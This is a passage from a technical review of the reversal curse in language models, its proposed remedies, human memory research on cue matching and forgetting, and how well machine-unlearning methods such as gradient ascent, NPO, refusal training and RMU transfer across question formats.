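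The training objective offers a simpler explanation. Most language models learn by next-token prediction, which minimises the loss

L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

A language model is trained to predict each token only from the tokens before it. In "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", it has to predict the title from the name. It predicts the name only from whatever came earlier in the document, so the loss has no term for predicting "Uriah Hawthorne" from "*Abyssal Melodies*", which is what the reversed question requires.

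A weight change that makes the title more likely after the name could, in principle, also link the title back to the name. But as Berglund and colleagues point out, each training step depends only on the current prediction, so training does not favor changes that would also help answer a later question in the other direction.

Theoretical work supports this account. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Zhu and colleagues for a simplified one-layer model. In this model, training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B but not the weight from B to A. The probability of B given A approaches one, while the probability of A given B never rises above chance.

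### Reversing the training text

If the problem is that the name never follows the description, one remedy is to reverse the text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once in normal order and once in reverse. The model still processes text from left to right, but in the reversed copy the description comes before the name.

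The results depended on how much of the text stayed in order. Reversing the order of all the words turns "Uriah Hawthorne" into "Hawthorne Uriah", which is little use to a model that must later write the name correctly. The researchers therefore also tried keeping names intact, and cutting the text into random segments of up to 25 tokens while keeping the order within each segment. They then fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on text about invented celebrities.

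| Fine-tuning text | Finding the name, after name-first sentences | Finding the description, after description-first sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Normal order only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Normal and reversed, names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Normal and reversed, random segments | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Keeping names intact helped the model produce names but hardly helped it produce descriptions, whose words were still in reverse order. Random segments could keep both names and descriptions intact.

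On Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, reverse training raised models' accuracy at recalling a person's full name from zero to at least 99% when they were given all six of the person's attributes. Given only the birth date, the models still scored zero. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the attributes, so the model links the name with the combination of attributes and not with the birth date alone.

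Golovneva and colleagues also used the method to pretrain models with 1.4 billion weights. When asked to name a parent's celebrity child, a model trained with mostly word-by-word reversal was right in at least one of ten attempts for 10.4% of questions, compared with 3.9% for a normal model trained with the same amount of computation. A version that reversed the order of random segments averaged 48.8% accuracy on standard benchmarks, slightly below the normal model's 49.4%, but the normal model was trained on twice as much distinct text.

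### Hiding words

Another remedy hides words and trains the model to restore them. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares two versions of this against next-token prediction. The first is masked language modelling, the method behind BERT, which fills each gap using the words on both sides. The second works with ordinary left-to-right models. The model sees a copy of the sentence with some words hidden, then learns to predict the full sentence that follows. When the name is hidden, the model sees the description before it has to produce the name.

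The study used four sets of invented facts. The simplest contained 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse, and the researchers trained small models on it from scratch. For the others, which included the invented celebrities, they fine-tuned BERT-Large and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The training data included many facts in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible, but it included each test fact in only one direction.

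| Invented facts | Masked language modelling | Left-to-right with masking | Either method, never hiding the first entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense objects | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Next-token prediction alone scored near zero. The last column shows a control in which the relation and the second entity were still hidden during training, but the first entity, which is the answer to the reversed question, never was. Accuracy fell to zero on every dataset where this test could be run. The model therefore had to practise producing the first entity, since seeing words from both sides was not enough.

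Coda-Forno and colleagues then varied what they hid in the simplest dataset. The left-to-right model had some success with any version that sometimes hid the first entity. For masked language modelling, only hiding both entities worked reliably. Practice at producing the answer is therefore necessary but not always sufficient.

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that models like BERT would not escape the reversal curse, because they already do badly on forward questions. The BERT result qualifies that view. Doing badly on forward questions may matter less with short sentences that contain a single fact than with a long biography.

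### Why masked diffusion models do better

Masked diffusion models also learn by restoring hidden words, but they can generate whole texts by starting with every position hidden and filling in the words over several steps. The reversal curse affects them less. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to predict A from B by filling in "___ is B". The reversed question, however, is "B is ___", with the gap after B instead of before it. Jeon and colleagues asked why training on the first form should help with the second.

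Their explanation separates what the model stores from where it looks. In a one-layer model, the score for putting A in a gap at position i is

score(A) = Σₖ αᵢₖ · Y(A, xₖ)

Here xₖ is the token at position k, αᵢₖ is the attention weight from the gap to that position, and Y(A, B) is how strongly the presence of B supports the answer A. Position affects α but not Y. Each training step on "___ is B" increases Y(A, B). The model uses the same Y(A, B) to answer "B is ___", so it gets better at that question too, provided that the attention weight from the gap to B is large enough.

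The researchers tested this by training one-layer models only on sequences in which the members of each pair appeared in the same order. With sequences of ten tokens, the diffusion model scored 43.1% on reversed questions, and a next-token model scored zero. The diffusion model's reverse accuracy fell to 11.5% when each token's representation included its position, so that the same token was represented differently at different positions. Accuracy rose to 99.8% with a scheme that only adds a distance-based amount to the attention scores.

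Fine-tuning LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, on facts about parents and children in one direction steadily raised the probability of the right answer in the other direction, but that probability stayed lower than in the trained direction. One would expect this result from the proof, although the proof covers only one layer.

Two positions share the value Y(A, B), but both belong to the same prediction, A from B. Predicting B from A uses a different number, Y(B, A), so the shared value does not mean that the model has a single entry for the whole fact.

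### Can a model learn to reverse without reversed examples?

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reduced the reversal curse by adding statements that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They used no text in which A follows B.

Their theory again concerns a one-layer model, whose weights can be pictured as a square with four blocks: A-to-A, A-to-B, B-to-A and B-to-B. Forward facts fill only the A-to-B block, so the B-to-A block, which reversed questions need, gives every candidate the same score. Adding identity statements fills the A-to-A and B-to-B blocks. Training tends towards the simplest weights that fit the data, measured by the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), and these weights fill the B-to-A block as well.

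In a two-by-two matrix whose last entry represents the reversed fact, the nuclear norm is about 2.24 if the other three entries are 1 and the last is 0. If the last entry is also 1, the norm falls to 2 because both rows are the same. The simplest completion, meaning the one with the lower norm, therefore includes the reversed fact.

In practice the effect was partial. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 randomly matched couples. Training on forward facts alone gave zero accuracy on reversed questions, and adding plain identity statements did not help. Accuracy reached about 50% when they rephrased the identity statements as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated the forward facts six times. It was nearly 100% when single-token numbers replaced the names, but only 10% for three-token names. The models also tended to learn a shortcut, answering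 that the wife of Bob is Bob.

This weakens the claim that a model must see reversed facts to answer reversed questions. It fits the masking control better, since "Alice" is a prediction target in the added statements, although the model never has to predict that name from "Bob".

### Do the two directions share one stored entry?

A model that answers in both directions might store one fact that it can retrieve either way, or two separate associations. Coda-Forno and colleagues used their masking methods to get models to answer in both directions, then looked inside those models for signs of a single stored fact.

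One experiment compared models' internal activations at the point where they had to supply the missing entity, once for the forward question and once for the reversed one. The measure was cosine distance, 1 − (u · v)/(|u||v|) for activations u and v, which is zero when the two point in the same direction. Averaged over 20 facts, the forward and reversed activations were far apart in both kinds of model. In the BERT-style model, the reversed version was about as far from the original as an unrelated fact was.

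Two distant activations could still be systematically related, for instance if reversing a fact always shifted the activations in the same way. To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the reversed activation from the forward one and trained a linear classifier to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. In the left-to-right model, the classifier could not tell reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the BERT-style model, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same entity. The researchers conclude that the results are consistent with a fact and its reversal being stored as two separate entries, but note that a nonlinear link remains possible.

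The distance between activations is limited evidence for how the weights store a fact. One activation is measured just before the model produces B and the other just before it produces A, so some distance would exist even if both used the same weights. A short distance would not prove shared storage either, since two separate facts on one topic can produce similar activations. Distance also suggests that left-to-right training groups facts by entity more strongly than BERT's training does, whereas the classifier suggests the opposite.

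A better test changes the weights for one direction and checks whether the other direction changes too. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, using small models trained from scratch on 1,000 invented families. The training data gave every relation for half of the families. For the other half, it gave sons, daughters and spouses but not mothers or fathers, which a model could infer from the relations given.

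All 27 models memorised their training data. Those with weak weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling weights towards zero, failed on the missing facts. With stronger weight decay, some still failed and others got nearly all of them right, depending partly on the random starting point.

In a model that avoided the reversal curse, the activations had a structure that lets one stored fact be used in both directions. Each relation had a matrix M that scored a pair of people as sᵀMo, where s and o are their activations. That score equals oᵀMᵀs, so the transposed matrix represents the inverse relation. In tests, the transposed matrix for "husband" could identify wives. A model with the reversal curse showed no such structure.

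Kim and colleagues then made 50 edits to each model, each changing one woman's husband to another man. Nearly every model learned the new fact. The change usually carried over to the reversed fact and to the couple's children in models without the reversal curse, but almost never in the others. The fit between the matrices and a model's activations explained 94% of the variation in how far its edits carried over.

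So the two directions of a fact need not be stored separately. But these models learned from clean, repetitive data that gave half of the families' relations in full, and nobody has shown that large pretrained models store both directions of ordinary facts together. In earlier studies of pretrained models, editing a fact in one direction generally left the other unchanged, which suggests separate storage.

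### When the fact is in the prompt

A model can easily reverse a statement in its prompt, whatever its weights contain. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider problem. The term "latent learning" comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty and ignored the food and water there. When they later needed food or water, they went straight to the right places, so they had learned the locations before they had any use for them.

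Researchers argue that training a language model on a fact in one direction often fails to make it available in the other. Suppose a model trains on a document that contains "Plato taught Aristotle" and learns to answer "Who did Plato teach?" The document also implies the answer to "Who taught Aristotle?" The model can answer both questions when the document is in the prompt, but otherwise it may answer only the first, even if it has learned from other examples how to answer questions like the second. The same applies to facts that take several steps to work out or that a user asks for in another language.

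As a remedy, Lampinen and colleagues gave models a retrieval system that always found the relevant training example and added it to the prompt. This improved results on many of their tests. Real search tools make mistakes, so the experiment shows what perfect retrieval could achieve. Models also had to learn to use the retrieved text, which depended on training examples where earlier information helped with a later part.

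A retrieved document can therefore restore a removed fact in both directions at once. A model may sometimes retrieve the fact itself by reasoning before it answers. Asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it could think of Tom Cruise as a candidate, recall his mother's name, and recognise the match. It would need to think of Cruise first, and a famous person is easier to think of than an obscure compound in a scientific paper.

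### What separate storage predicts for removal

Suppose a model can recall a fact in both directions, and a developer unlearns it using only questions that ask for the title of Hawthorne's work. If the model stores the two directions separately, accuracy on those questions should fall while accuracy on "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" stays about the same, so transfer between the directions would be close to 0. If both directions rely on one shared entry, accuracy should fall on both kinds of question, and transfer should be close to 1. The same pattern should appear when the developer unlearns with the reversed question and tests the original one.

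This is still a prediction. Testing it requires asking unlearned models reversed questions that they could answer before unlearning. Many facts from specialised papers would not qualify, because the training data may have stated them in only one order.

The unlearning method also affects the result. A method that only makes the title less likely as an answer could leave the composer's name just as likely, even if the model stores the fact once. RMU disrupts the model's activations on all of the forget text, so it could damage both directions even if the model stores them separately. Low or high transfer would be convincing evidence about storage only if it appeared across several methods, without general damage to the model.

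Unlearning a fact should also remove answers that the model reaches by first writing out that fact. For example, if a model writes out a person's birth month to work out whether it is even-numbered, then unlearning the month should remove both the month and the answer about whether it is even-numbered, although the forget set never included that second question.

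## What does research on human memory say about matching cues?

A person may fail to recall a word from one cue and then recall it from another. The best-known explanation is encoding specificity, the principle that a cue retrieves a memory to the extent that it matches what the person encoded when learning it. This is a good reason to test for a removed fact in more than one format, but it doesn't help much in predicting how far removal in one format will extend to others, because experiments on deliberate forgetting have had conflicting results and people store and retrieve facts differently from language models.

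### Available and accessible memories

*Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) calls a memory available if it is still stored, and accessible if the person can retrieve it with the cues they have. By analogy, a suppressed fact in a language model is available but not accessible, while an erased one is neither.

Their experiment used 929 high-school pupils in the Toronto area. Each pupil heard one list of 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped by category, such as "crimes: treason, theft". The pupils had to remember the words but not the category names. Half of them then wrote down the words they could recall on numbered lines, and the other half did the same on a sheet that also listed the category names.

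The category names helped most when the list had 48 words from 48 categories. Pupils recalled about 35 words with the names and about 16 without. Both groups had heard the same recording without knowing how the researchers would test them, so they should have stored about the same amount. The pupils without the names must have stored many words they could not produce. When they received the names in a second test, they recalled significantly more words from eight of the nine lists.

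Category names might have helped pupils guess words rather than remember them. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this with a list of 24 words in six categories, where the names made a fairly small difference. Pupils who had the names wrote down 3.1 more words on average. If they were only guessing, about 0.16 of those extra words should have been correct, but they got 1.7 more words correct.

The category names helped pupils recall words from more categories. Once pupils had recalled one word from a category, they recalled the same number of words from it with or without the name, an average of 2.32 in lists with several words per category. A pupil who missed a category missed every word in it, so failures came in groups.

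### Strong cues that fail

The pupils heard the category names during learning, so the experiment could not show whether a cue has to be present at that stage. Thomson and Tulving (1970) tested this in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval* with pairs of words. Students studied a target such as BLACK either alone, next to a weakly related word ("train"), or next to a strongly related one ("white"). In earlier surveys, people who heard a strong cue gave the target as their first association 42% of the time on average, compared with 1% for a weak cue. If cues work because of such long-standing associations, "white" should help people recall BLACK however they studied it.

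The first experiment had a mixed result. Students who had studied 24 target words with weak cues recalled 15.7 of them with the same cues, 10.7 with no cues, and 13.9 with strong cues they had not seen before. Encoding specificity, taken strictly, predicts that the new strong cues would not help at all. The rival view predicts recall of about 19, the number students recalled with strong cues after studying the targets alone.

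Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues while studying. They therefore began a second experiment with two lists that used the same weak cues at study and test, so that students would learn to rely on them. They switched the cues after those two lists.

| Studied with | Tested with | Words recalled, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | No cue | 11.0 |
| No cue | Weak cue | 10.3 |
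| No cue | Strong cue | 16.3–16.8 |
| Weak cue | Same weak cue | 18.3 |
| Weak cue | No cue | 7.1 |
| Weak cue | Strong cue | 5.4–5.5 |

After plain study, strong cues raised recall by about half. After study with weak cues, they were no better than a blank sheet.

The sudden switch might have confused the students, so in a third experiment Thomson and Tulving labelled the cues on the test sheet as old or new. After studying with weak cues, students recalled 73% of targets when tested with the same cues and 33% with new strong ones. When strong cues at study were replaced by weak ones at the test, recall was only 3%. Thomson and Tulving could not explain why this was so much worse, and acknowledged that the asymmetry fits the rival view better. Associations formed before the experiment seem to help recall, but much less than the rival view requires.

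### Words that people recall but fail to recognise

People sometimes recall a word they failed to recognise, so a multiple-choice test may miss leftover knowledge, even though recognising an answer is usually easier than producing it. In Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?*, 16 people studied 48 word pairs until they had recalled them all perfectly twice. They then failed to recognise about 10% of the words they had learned.

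A 1973 experiment by Tulving and Thomson produced a much larger effect. *Encoding specificity revisited* (2012) describes its four steps:

1. People studied weakly related pairs such as "whisky–WATER", with instructions to learn the word in capitals.
2. They saw a new, strong cue, such as "lake", and wrote down six words that it brought to mind. These often included "water".
3. They circled any of their own words that they recognised from the study list.
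4. They saw the original cues, such as "whisky", and tried to recall the words in capitals.

Participants recalled 63% of the targets in the last step but recognised only 24% of the targets they had written down themselves. The usual explanation is that someone who studies "whisky–WATER" encodes water as a drink. After "lake", the same word means something to swim in, so it does not match the memory.

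Recognition also varied greatly from word to word. More than half of the people who wrote down CUT, BUG or QUEEN recognised it, while nobody recognised COLD, LIGHT or WATER, although at least 13 people had written down each one. *Encoding specificity revisited* tested whether the difference depends on how well the two senses of a word agree. In one experiment, 60 people studied words such as WOMAN with a cue of similar meaning ("milkmaid") or a contrasting one ("groom"), and later generated the word from "female" or "man". Matching the type of cue made a difference only when the cue at study was a contrasting one. In that case, people recognised 53% of the words they had generated from another contrasting cue and 32% of those from a similar one. After similar cues at study, recognition was 46% either way.

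These experiments all tested memory for a recent event, the appearance of a word on a list. Language models store something closer to general knowledge. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, found the same effect in general knowledge, without a study phase. He asked 54 people which surnames on a list belonged to famous people, then gave them cues for recalling the same names. They had failed to recognise 53.4% of the names they later recalled.

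The effect nearly disappears when a name can mean only one person. Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, compared common surnames such as Cooper with rare ones such as Kierkegaard. Students marked the surnames they recognised as famous, then recalled surnames from cues such as "Author of *The Last of the Mohicans*: James Fenimore". They had not marked about 35% of the common names they recalled, but only 1.4% of the rare ones. "Cooper" on its own may bring to mind a neighbour, whereas most people know of at most one Kierkegaard.

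If models resembled people in this respect, recognition failure would be a minor problem for facts about rare compounds, whose names have one meaning, and a larger problem for ambiguous abbreviations. Multiple-choice questions for models also differ from these recognition tests because the options appear with a question, which usually makes the intended meaning clear.

### Studying for a particular test

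Memory for a word also depends on what a person does with it while studying. Morris, Bransford and Franks (1977) had people judge whether a word fitted a sentence, based either on meaning ("train" in "The ___ had a silver engine") or on sound ("eagle" in "___ rhymes with legal"). On an ordinary recognition test, people recognised 84% of the words they had judged by meaning and 63% of those they had judged by sound. But when asked which new words rhymed with studied ones, they identified 33% of the rhymes for words judged by meaning and 49% for words judged by sound.

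The best way to study depends on the mental work that the test requires, a principle psychologists call transfer-appropriate processing. Many had previously thought that attention to meaning always produced better memory.

The idea fits the OLMo 2 results of Lee and colleagues, where the test format affected whether the model appeared to learn better from original or rewritten documents. It also suggests grouping formats by what the model must produce, with direct questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts in one group and multiple choice in another. The rejection-tuning results of Ye and colleagues fit this grouping, since removing knowledge with direct questions carried over much better to fill-in-the-blank prompts than to multiple choice.

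### Divers and their surroundings

The most famous evidence for matching cues comes from Godden and Baddeley (1975), who had 18 divers learn lists of 36 words on land or underwater and then recall them in one of those places. After learning on land, the divers recalled on average 13.5 words on land and 8.6 underwater. After learning underwater, they recalled 11.4 underwater and 8.4 on land. Overall, they recalled about a third fewer words when the place changed.

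This result is famous, but the evidence for it is mixed. In a later study, Godden and Baddeley found no such effect when divers only had to recognise the words. Murre (2021) repeated the original recall experiment and found no advantage to recalling words in the place where they were learned. We can infer little about word pairs from this failed replication, because in word pairs the cue is part of what people study, but it is a reason not to assume that just any resemblance between learning and testing will help.

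### Does the match itself do the work?

Nairne (2002), in *The myth of the encoding-retrieval match*, argues that matching usually accompanies good recall without causing it. He says recall depends on whether the cue is diagnostic, meaning that it points to the target and not to other memories. A closer match can therefore improve recall, make no difference or impair it.

A simple formula shows how harm is possible. Suppose that the chance of retrieving a target depends on how well the cue matches it compared with everything else in memory:

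P(target) = match with target / sum of matches with all memories

In an invented example, a cue matches the target with strength 1 and each of five other memories with strength 0.2. The chance of retrieving the target is 1/2. Adding a feature to the cue that all six memories share, such as the room where the person learned them, raises every match by 0.5. The cue now matches the target better, at 1.5, but the chance of retrieving it falls to 1.5/5, or 30%.

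*Memory as Discrimination* (2012) reports experiments that separated the two factors by varying how much the cues at study and test overlapped and whether each cue belonged to only one target. Increasing the overlap lowered recall when it also made the cues less specific to the target. In *Investigating the encoding-retrieval match in recognition memory*, Dewhurst and Knott had people read words or generate them, for example by solving anagrams. Repeating the activity at test improved recognition when each person had done both activities, but reduced it when separate groups did each. Nairne's argument may explain this, since having solved an anagram for a word helps a person distinguish it only if they read some of the other words.

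Critics also charge that encoding specificity is circular. Nobody can directly observe what a person encoded, so a supporter can say that a cue matched the memory if it works and didn't match if it fails. Thomson and Tulving came close to this when they explained their awkward first result by supposing that students had ignored the cues, but they avoided circularity by designing a new experiment that could have proved them wrong. Muter's results with rare surnames are harder for the theory to explain. A supporter could say that "Kierkegaard" matches its memory better than "Cooper" does, but Muter points out that this doesn't explain why the two kinds of name should differ.

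Circularity is less of a problem for language models, because researchers can choose the training text and examine the activations, as Allen-Zhu and Li did in the biography experiments. Those experiments also support encoding specificity over the view that only a cue's diagnostic value matters. Each name belonged to one person and was therefore a fully diagnostic cue, but models trained on a single biography per person could seldom use it.

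### Do suppressed memories stay hidden from new cues?

Encoding specificity concerns the match between the cues present at learning and those present at testing. The format gap also involves the match between the prompts used to remove knowledge and those used to query the model afterwards. The closest human equivalents are experiments in which people try to forget something, or forget it as a side effect of remembering something else.

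Woodward and Bjork (1971), in *Forgetting and Remembering in Free Recall*, showed people lists of words and told them after each word whether to remember or forget it. At the end, they unexpectedly asked for all of the words, and people recalled very few of those they had been told to forget. In a second experiment, the lists contained words from shared categories. People recalled the words they had been told to forget quite well if the same category also contained words they had been told to remember, possibly because the related words served as cues. A researcher who had run only the first experiment might have concluded that the instruction to forget erased the words.

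Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994) studied unintentional forgetting. People learned pairs such as "fruit–orange" and "fruit–banana", then practised recalling some of them from cues such as "fruit–or___". They later recalled 74% of the practised words, 38% of the unpractised words from the same categories, and 49% of the words from categories they had not practised at all. Practising "orange" had made "banana" harder to recall, an effect called retrieval-induced forgetting.

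"Orange" may now come to mind so readily after "fruit" that it blocks an intact memory of "banana", or recalling "orange" may have weakened the memory of "banana" itself. An independent probe, a cue that played no part in the practice, can distinguish these explanations. If "banana" is only blocked, a cue such as "monkey" should bring it back, whereas if the memory is weaker, recall from that cue should also be worse.

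Anderson and Spellman (1995) found evidence of weakening, since practising "red–blood" made people worse at recalling "strawberry", which they had studied under "food". But Williams and Zacks (2001) failed to replicate this, and Camp, Pecher and Schmidt (2007) found no forgetting when they used independent cues that people had not studied. Murayama and colleagues (2014) did find some forgetting with independent cues in a meta-analysis of many experiments.

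The think/no-think task tests deliberate suppression. Anderson and Green (2001) taught people word pairs such as "ordeal–roach", then repeatedly showed them some of the first words and asked them to keep the second word out of mind. After 16 attempts, people recalled fewer of the suppressed words than of the second words from pairs they had not seen in that phase. They also recalled fewer when given an independent probe such as "insect–r___", which suggested that suppression had affected the memory of "roach" and not only its link with "ordeal".

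Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this effect. Bulevich and colleagues (2006) found no reliable suppression in three experiments. Wiechert and colleagues (2023) registered their plans in advance and tested 150 people online with an experimenter present. The effect was close to zero with the original cues (0.03 standard deviations) and with independent probes (0.06). The effect is fragile at the very least, though the online setting might have contributed to the near-zero result.

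These experiments therefore provide a good test design but no dependable answer. For a language model, an independent probe is a prompt that leads to the same fact without resembling any prompt in the forget set. If unlearning only broke the link between certain questions and their answers, such a probe should still retrieve the fact.

Research on human memory also suggests that these probes can be less independent than they look. Someone who sees "insect–r___" may silently think back to "ordeal". A model that reasons before answering can also write out its own cues, so its answer may not show whether the fact came from the cue in the question or from one the model wrote. Comparing answers with and without reasoning would help to separate these cases.

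### Attention as a kind of memory

Chauvet (2024), in *Memory GAPS*, gave one of Tulving's tests to a small model, Mistral 7B. The model received a list of 48 common words, then cues that were copies of listed words, related words, rhymes or unrelated words. With the list in the same prompt, it recognised every copy and made no false identifications. With the list earlier in a conversation, it accepted 46% of the copies and 41–50% of the words that were not on the list, so it hardly distinguished between them. The list was always in the model's context, so these results do not concern facts in its weights.

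Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, apply encoding specificity to the internal workings of larger models. They study how attention works in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It combines them as follows:

Attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

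Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ measures how well each query matches each key. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, which the layer uses to average the values. Dinh and colleagues propose that queries act as retrieval cues, keys as an index to memories, and values as the content.

To test this, they paired prompts of the same length and similar structure but with different correct answers. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" would be a simple pair. While a model processed the France prompt, they replaced its keys, its values, or both with those from the Italy prompt. They stopped once the model had produced the first token of its answer.

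| Taken from the other prompt | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Values | The other prompt's answer in about 50% of cases (OLMo 2) to 90% (Qwen2.5) |
| Keys and values | The other prompt's answer in 100% of cases, in every model |
| Keys | Correct in only about 30–40% of cases, but without a switch to the other answer |

Dinh and colleagues compare the last row to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, where the content is present but the search fails. They compare the first row to hallucination, where the search succeeds but returns the wrong content.

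The experiment concerns cues within a prompt rather than the match between training and query formats. "Rome" appears in neither prompt, so the model has to get it from its weights, which did not change. The swapped values carry the information that the prompt concerns Italy to the rest of the network, which then retrieves Italy's capital in the usual way. Swapping both keys and values leaves little of the France prompt except its queries, so the 100% result is unsurprising. Swapping only the keys could lower accuracy by sending attention to the wrong places, whether or not keys work like an index to memories.

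Their second experiment comes closer to testing memory stored in the weights. They collected passages from well-known books that each model could continue word for word, giving it 512 tokens and checking the next 40. They then chose 20 keywords per book and set the keys of those words to zero in a few selected attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. This prevented other words from attending to the keywords in those heads. For *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the keywords included "Alice", "dormouse" and "caterpillar".

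Blocking keywords generally harmed recitation more than blocking the same number of random words, except in the two Llama 2 models, where the method of choosing keywords made little difference. In OLMo 2, the researchers had to block the keywords in all attention heads. Recitation then fell sharply, while blocking random words had little effect.

This suggests that distinctive words help a model retrieve a memorised text. But every prompt was the training text itself, so the experiment did not test requests for the same content in another format. Keywords also can't fully explain the format problem, since the biography models failed on questions that contained the same names as the biographies.

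### Where people and models differ

| | People in memory experiments | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the test usually asks | Which words were on a recent list | What is true |
| Exposure to the material | Often one presentation lasting seconds | Often many passes or many wordings |
| Recalling a pair in reverse | Usually about as good as forwards | Often close to zero after training in one direction |
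| Effect of taking a test | Changes later recall | Leaves the weights unchanged |
| Cause of forgetting | Instructions, effort or competing memories | Further training that changes the weights |
| Ways to look for a hidden memory | More cues | More cues, probes of activations and fine-tuning |

The third row is the clearest case where human memory would be a poor guide to models. Kahana (2002) found that people who can recall the second word of a pair from the first can generally also recall the first from the second, as if they had stored the pair as a whole. Anyone who expected the same of models would have predicted no reversal curse.

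Retrieval-induced forgetting shows that asking a person for one item can change their recall of another, so psychologists must limit how many cues they try or use separate groups of people. Researchers can start every question from the same saved model, so they can test one fact in a hundred formats, before and after unlearning, without any question affecting the others.

A person who tries to forget "roach" can't directly control how the brain stores it, whereas an unlearning method changes a model's weights directly. We therefore can't tell from how people forget whether an unlearning method will erase a fact or only suppress it.

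## Does unlearning in one format remove knowledge from other formats?

Unlearning in one format usually removes only part of the knowledge a model shows in other formats. When Ye and colleagues made Llama 3 unlearn famous people by training it on running text, the probability of the right answer fell by 49% on fill-in-the-blank prompts but by only 20% on multiple choice. The main exception is RMU. Running it on scientific papers can lower a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions to below chance.

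Llama 3 was trained on text about these people in many wordings and could answer questions about them in every format before unlearning. Unlearning in one format can therefore fail to remove knowledge from other formats, even when the model had learned to answer in all of them.

### What each method minimises

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. Training normally lowers the loss −log p(y | x), where x is the text so far and y is the text that follows. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

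L = E[log p(y | x)]

where E is the average over the forget set. A log-probability has no lower limit, so this training has no natural end point and can wreck the model if it runs for too long. A common remedy, gradient difference, combines it with normal training on the retain set. Each step changes the weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ + η (w₁ ∇L_forget − w₂ ∇L_retain)

L_forget and L_retain are the ordinary losses on the forget and retain sets, η is the step size, and w₁ and w₂ set the balance between forgetting and retaining.

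Negative preference optimization, or NPO, instead weakens the push as the unwanted text becomes less likely. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) derives it from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. NPO drops the preferred answer and keeps the unwanted one. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) writes the loss as

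L = (2/β) · E[log(1 + r^β)], with r = p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)

where p₀ is the original model's probability and β is a positive constant. Differentiating this gives the gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the factor is also 1 and the two methods take the same step. With β at 0.9, the factor has dropped to about 0.03 by the time the text is a hundred times less likely than before, and training nearly stops. As β approaches zero the factor stays at 1, and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

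Refusal training, which Ye and colleagues call rejection tuning, minimises −log p("I don't know" | question). The right answer does not appear in this loss, so its probability falls only because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one. Developers can also use DPO for unlearning, with a refusal as the preferred reply and the model's original answer as the unwanted one.

RMU leaves the output out of its loss altogether. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with the benchmark of hazardous knowledge on which most researchers test it. In the description that Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, give, the loss at a chosen layer is

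L = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where h(x) and h₀(x) are the activations of the new and the original model, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. The first term is the push towards a random direction, and the second keeps activations on retain text where they were. According to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), RMU disturbs activations in only a short window of layers, which makes it cheap to run.

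Gradient ascent and NPO make particular words less likely, and refusal training makes a particular reply more likely. RMU instead changes how the model processes text about a topic, regardless of what the model has to write next.

### Two hundred famous people in four formats

Ye and colleagues built a benchmark, ORT, to compare formats directly. It covers 200 well-known people, whom the models know from pretraining, and uses four formats: ordinary questions, fill-in-the-blank prompts, multiple-choice questions, and questions whose answers the model must spell out character by character. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash converted the fill-in-the-blank prompts into multiple-choice questions and the ordinary questions into spelling questions, so each pair of formats tests the same facts.

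Gradient ascent and NPO train on running text like that used in pretraining, while refusal training and DPO train on questions. Each format has more than 300 training examples per person. The researchers unlearned one person at a time and averaged the results over the first 100. The table shows the drop in the probability Llama 3 gave to the right answer, with the drop on the retain set in brackets.

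| Method and training format | Question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled-out answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, running text | 42.5% (8.4%) | 49.0% (21.0%) | 20.0% (8.4%) | 14.6% (4.2%) |
| NPO, running text | 46.8% (6.4%) | 53.4% (21.3%) | 19.6% (6.9%) | 17.3% (5.3%) |
| Refusal training, questions | 58.1% (48.1%) | 34.0% (29.1%) | 5.7% (5.3%) | 19.2% (13.9%) |
| DPO, questions | 48.9% (33.0%) | 27.3% (20.4%) | 4.5% (1.2%) | 11.6% (6.1%) |

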